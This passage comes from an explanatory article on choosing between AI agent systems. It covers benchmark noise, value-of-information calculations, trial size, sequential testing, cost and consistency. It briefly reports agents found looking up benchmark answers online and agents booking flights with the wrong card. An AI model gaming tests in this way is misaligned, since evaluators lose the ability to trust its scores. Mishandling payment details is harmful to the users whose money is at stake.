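| OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | about 445 | 1.8 points | 0.4 to 3.2 (90%) |
| Two agents in *Mid-Harness* | 98 | 4.8 points | −0.7 to 10.2 (95%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, before and after training | 731 | 4.8 points | −0.2 to 9.7 (95%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, before and after training | 89 | 14.6 points | 1.8 to 26.8 (95%) |

The rule is too strict for the first row, where both scaffolds ran the same model twice on the same tasks. The evidence for that 1.8-point gap is modest because it was one of twelve comparisons, but the gap's size alone is no reason to dismiss it. Even smaller gaps can count on large question sets. Kotawala found that a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions was borderline significant, with p-values of 0.049 or 0.054 depending on the test.

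In the second and third rows, gaps well above 3 points still can't be distinguished from zero. The SWE-Bench Pro interval is calculated as if the two scores were independent, so a paired analysis might distinguish that gap from zero. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the interval for a gap of nearly 15 points only just excludes zero.

A buyer can set a threshold for a benchmark by adding the chance margin to the largest likely effect of any difference in setup. If two systems each ran once through the same 500 SWE-bench tasks, and one passed where the other failed on 12% of them, the chance margin is 3.0 points. A difference in memory could add about 1.5, making the threshold 4.5 points. On 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with different results on 20%, the chance margin is 9.3 points. The threshold is then about 11 points for a moderate difference in resources and 15 for an extreme one, not counting any effect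 of a different scaffold.

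## Whether to choose now or test further

A buyer facing a gap below that threshold can choose the leading system or test further. Health economists compare the two options by calculating the value of information, which is how much a further test is expected to improve the choice. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes the value of perfect information, which would remove all uncertainty, from the value of sample information, which comes from one particular dataset. No test can provide perfect information, but its value is easy to calculate and is an upper limit on the value of any test.

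### What perfect knowledge would be worth

In the earlier example, system A led system B by 72% to 70%, and the sampling error of the gap was 2.9 points. Suppose the buyer also thinks that the benchmark's flaws typically shift the gap by about 3 points in either direction. The combined uncertainty is √(2.9² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, and the regret formula derived earlier gives an expected regret of about 0.85 points for choosing A. This is also the value of perfect information, because there is a 32% chance that B is really better, by 2.7 points on average, and a buyer who knew that B was better would switch.

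To turn points into money, the buyer needs to know how many tasks depend on the choice. *Cost-effectiveness of direct surgery versus preoperative octreotide therapy* multiplies the value per patient by the number of patients over the useful life of the treatments. If the buyer expects to run 100,000 tasks before replacing the system, 0.85 points is about 850 failures. At $2 per failure, perfect knowledge is worth about $1,700, which is the most any test could be worth.

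The answer changes quickly with the stakes and the size of the lead:

| A's lead | Tasks | Cost of a failure | Most that testing could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5,000 | $2 | $85 |
| 2 points | 100,000 | $2 | $1,700 |
| 2 points | 100,000 | $50 | $42,500 |
| 8 points | 100,000 | $2 | $90 |
| 8 points | 100,000 | $50 | $2,200 |

In the first row, two hours of an employee's time would probably cost more than the mistake, so the buyer should take A. In the third row, a serious trial is easy to justify.

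The 3 points for benchmark flaws are a guess, and raising that guess to 6 points raises the ceiling in the second row from $1,700 to about $3,600. Distrusting a benchmark is therefore a good reason to test further, even when it is no reason to prefer B.

### What a real trial returns

A trial on the buyer's own tasks avoids the benchmark's flaws but has its own sampling error. Let d be A's lead on the benchmark, s the buyer's current uncertainty about it (4.2 points here), and τ the standard error of the gap in the planned trial. The trial will move the buyer's best estimate of the lead, and the typical size of that move is

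v = s² / √(s² + τ²)

The value of the trial is then

v φ(d/v) − d Φ(−d/v)

This is the regret formula with v in place of s. In a very large trial, τ is near zero, so v approaches s and the value approaches the ceiling.

Suppose the two systems get different results on 20% of tasks, which makes τ about √(0.2/n) for n tasks. Suppose also that running both systems on a task and grading the results costs $5. For the $1,700 case, the figures are roughly:

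| Tasks in the trial | Standard error of the gap | Value of the trial | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.2 points | $280 | $150 | $130 |
| 100 | 4.5 points | $810 | $500 | $310 |
| 150 | 3.7 points | $1,000 | $750 | $250 |
| 620 | 1.8 points | $1,460 | $3,100 | −$1,640 |

A trial of about 100 tasks is best here, although it would often leave the gap statistically unresolved. If ten times as much money depended on the choice, the 620-task trial would cost $3,100 and return $14,600, making it a better choice than the smaller trials.

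These figures leave out delay and the work of setting up the trial. A day of an engineer's time could easily use up the $310. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence* subtracts the money spent on a study and the cost of waiting for its results. A company that keeps an old, weaker system running during the trial should do the same.

### Running a trial on one's own tasks

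The tasks should be a random sample of recent real work, such as the past three months of support tickets, because people who pick tasks by hand tend to remember the unusual ones. The sample should leave out any task used to tune the prompts, and closely related tasks should count as a group.

Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) recommends testing on common tasks of medium difficulty, because a task that every system passes or every system fails doesn't show which is better. A trial on such tasks requires less testing, but the gap between systems will be larger in the trial than across the whole workload. If these tasks make up 40% of the work and the systems do equally well on the rest, a 10-point gap in the trial is only a 4-point gap overall.

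Both systems should attempt every task from the same starting state, in the scaffold the company will use and with the same limits on time and memory. Agents that can change records need a copy of the database. The buyer should write down what counts as success before seeing any output, because they may otherwise adjust the standard to suit a favourite. Someone other than the grader should then remove the system names and shuffle the outputs.

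Not every output needs grading. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) point out in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* that when two versions of a model give the same final answer to a question, their scores on it are known to be equal without grading. A buyer who also wants to know each system's success rate still has to grade a sample of the matching answers.

The disagreements are worth reading one by one, together with the agents' logs. A system may have failed because it lacked the ability, because a connection timed out, or because the grader misread a correct answer. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used a language model to search the logs of agent runs on four benchmarks and checked a sample of its findings by hand. They found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online. They also found that a scaffold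 supplied with τ-bench contained examples from the test, and discarded the scaffold's results after paying for the runs. A few of the tasks that both systems passed are worth reading too, because the systems may have used the same shortcut.

Building the task set can be the slowest part. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study based on interviews with 20 teams and a wider survey, reports that two teams in fields without public data spent months collecting and labelling examples. It also reports that several teams had settled on a less laborious method. They started with a small set of questions and agreed answers, then added cases from real use after an expert had reviewed them.

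### How many tasks a trial needs

If the systems disagree on a share D of tasks and the true gap is g, the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level is about

n = 7.84 × (D − g²) / g²

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². With disagreement on 20% of tasks, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 150 tasks and a 5-point gap about 620. A 2-point gap like the one in the example would take about 3,900, which few buyers could afford to grade. Systems that disagree less often need fewer tasks. At 10% disagreement, a 5-point gap takes about 310.

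For small trials, an exact version of McNemar's test is better than a formula based on the bell curve. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, explains that the test ignores tasks on which both systems did equally well and treats each disagreement as a coin toss. If a trial of 150 tasks produced 30 disagreements, A would have to win at least 21 of them for a significant result.

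A trial of 30 tasks would produce about six disagreements. The result would be significant only if one system won all six, which gives a p-value of 0.03, while a 5 to 1 split gives 0.22. Even if A is really 10 points better, and so wins three-quarters of disagreements on average, it will win all six only about 18% of the time. Microsoft suggests starting with five to ten scenarios, which would produce one or two disagreements, too few to tell close systems apart.

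Small trials can still reveal large problems. A fault that affects 10% of tasks has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 tasks. If a system that scored 80% on the benchmark solves only 15 of the buyer's 30 tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate on that work runs from 33% to 67%, so the benchmark score doesn't apply to that work. Thirty tasks also give a first estimate of cost, speed and the rate of disagreement, which the buyer needs to plan a larger trial.

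The buyer can also combine a small trial with the benchmark, weighting each result by its precision. In the example, B would have to solve at least three more of the 30 tasks than A to overturn A's 2-point lead.

### Stopping a trial early

Checking the results five times as they arrive, and stopping once an ordinary significance test shows one system ahead, raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from clinical trials that sets a stricter cutoff for every planned check, so that the overall chance stays at 5%.

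In a test on 1,000 pairs of models from a leaderboard for systems that interpret images, the method usually saved at least 60% of the testing when two models were more than 2 points apart. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full benchmark of about 14,400 examples. Adding a rule to stop once the gap was shown to be within 2 points saved much of that testing. A buyer with a few hundred tasks will save less testing, but the rule still lets them end a trial by concluding that the systems are close enough to choose on price.

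Zhou and colleagues' method reaches a similar three-way verdict of better, worse or within a tolerance. A judge model first predicts which version wins each task, and people then label tasks one at a time to correct the judge's estimate. Each statistical test works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a hypothesis, such as "the new version is no more than 2 points better". If the hypothesis is true, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler is unlikely to get rich. For a 5% limit on wrong verdicts, the test rejects the hypothesis when the money reaches 40 units.

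Checking only the cases where the judge is unsure may not reduce grading. In their results, a common labelling method that concentrates on those cases needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. If people rarely check the confident predictions, the test has to allow for a large error among them, so it can only bet small amounts.

### When the benchmark measures the wrong thing

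More tasks of the same kind don't help if the score leaves out something the decision depends on. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) gives an example from materials science. A leaderboard scores models on predicting a material's formation energy, but the user needs to know whether its band gap, an electrical property, exceeds a threshold. Decisions based only on the formation-energy predictions were wrong for 20.3% of materials. Measuring the band gap in every doubtful case, which meant nearly every material, cut this to 0.128%.

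The extra measurement was worth making if it cost less than 20.7% as much as a wrong decision. In a toxicology dataset, where only 1.19% of decisions were wrong to begin with, the limit was 1.18%. Buyers of AI systems often lack measurements of what a run costs and how consistently the system succeeds.

### Cost

Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks and recorded the cost of each run. They looked for the systems with the best accuracy at each budget, and the most expensive model was among them on only one benchmark. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and another cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two points. Paying for longer reasoning left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. Newer models have since replaced these, and the prices date from September 2025, but nothing suggests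 that price has become a good guide to accuracy.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, argues that buyers should look at dollar costs rather than stand-ins such as the number of active parameters. One model maker used that number to present its model as costing about the same as a rival, although a hosting company charged twice as much for its model as for the rival.

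A price difference also changes how much further testing is worth. In the worked example, A's lead is worth 4 cents per task, so B is the better buy if A costs 10 cents more per task. The most that testing could be worth then falls from $1,700 to about $1,150, because A would have to be more than 5 points better to justify its higher price.

One system's failures can also do more harm than another's. Kapoor and colleagues note that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. In their logs, some agents booked flights with the wrong card. A buyer can weigh such failures separately in a trial, though 30 runs without a serious failure can't rule out one that happens once in 100 runs.

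### Consistency

Two systems with the same success rate can behave very differently when they repeat a task. Suppose one always solves the same 80% of tasks, while the other has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Over five attempts per task, the first succeeds every time on 80% of tasks and the second on only 33%. Staff can learn which tasks not to give the first system, but they have to check everything the second one does.

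Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by running each task several times and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. The first system would score 1 and the second about 0.36. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two agent benchmarks. Overall reliability, which also includes how well agents handle rephrased instructions and predict their own success, improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

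*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in newer models. The benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their chance of getting all four variants in a family right on four tries each (16 out of 16) averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

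Repetition alone accounts for little of the drop. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 95.6% on one try and 93.8% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, but 80.5% when it also had to handle all the variants. A buyer with a limited budget may therefore learn more from testing slightly reworded tasks than from rerunning the same ones.

The strict score also makes small differences look large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict score. Much of the wider gap is arithmetic, since a model with a small error rate has 16 chances to fail. Only two pairs of neighbours among the 18 models swapped places under the strict score, so it is more useful for deciding whether a system can work unsupervised than for ranking systems. A system's strict score may not carry over to other work, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions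 that at least one model had already got wrong, and most of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

Consistency matters more when no one checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but may be unacceptable if its output takes effect directly.

### How practitioners use benchmarks

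People who choose AI systems professionally seem to use benchmark scores mainly to rule systems out. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy that September. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but a low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it adopted. One engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project. A software developer said they had never seen anyone base a decision about launching a product on a benchmark.

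The researchers interviewed were more willing than people in product and policy work to accept a higher score as success in itself. Interviewees in product and policy wanted to know whether a model was good enough for a particular use, and many built their own tests or relied on people trying the model out. The interviews can't show how common these habits are. Nearly all the participants were men, all the interviews took place in the United States, and some participants came through referrals.

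In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark set of their own and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. Teams tried the most powerful models they could get and kept what worked. Many paid little attention to running costs because the alternative was paying for the time of doctors or senior engineers.

This informal testing leaves many companies unsure of their choices. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. At 70.4% of them, developers did the testing as a side task, and 63% of the companies had little confidence that a model update improved their product.

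### When a rough ranking is good enough

A small team can reasonably skip further testing. If it runs 5,000 tasks and each failure costs $2, knowing for certain which system is better is worth $85 by the calculation above. If it can change models by editing one line of configuration, it can choose the top-scoring system today and switch when users complain.

Frequent releases strengthen the argument for choosing now, because whichever system a company chooses will be replaced sooner. Kelly and colleagues finished collecting questions in late July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models in their November results came out after that. A company that expected to keep a system for a year but replaces it after three months will run a quarter of the tasks, which cuts the $1,700 ceiling to about $425. A six-week trial would take up about half of those three months.

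Although individual benchmarks have flaws, a model that does well on several public tests will probably also do well on another. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two underlying factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models on the benchmarks they had in common. From a model's scores on five benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict its other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. Their predictions ranked 92.1% of model pairs correctly, allowing a five-point margin on the true scores. But that margin is wider than the gap between most close rivals, and a company's own work may differ from all 133 benchmarks.

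Testing also takes less work after the first time. A team that keeps its tasks, starting states and grading rules can run the next release through them in hours, as Microsoft recommends, so the work of building the set serves several decisions. With new models arriving every few months, a set of 100 tasks may be worth building even if no single choice would justify it.

Relying on a rough ranking is hardest to justify when switching systems is hard. Some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* found that their prompts, scaffolds and tests had become tied to one model's behaviour, and that a newer model could break the whole workflow. At least one team kept an old model running alongside its replacement for this reason.
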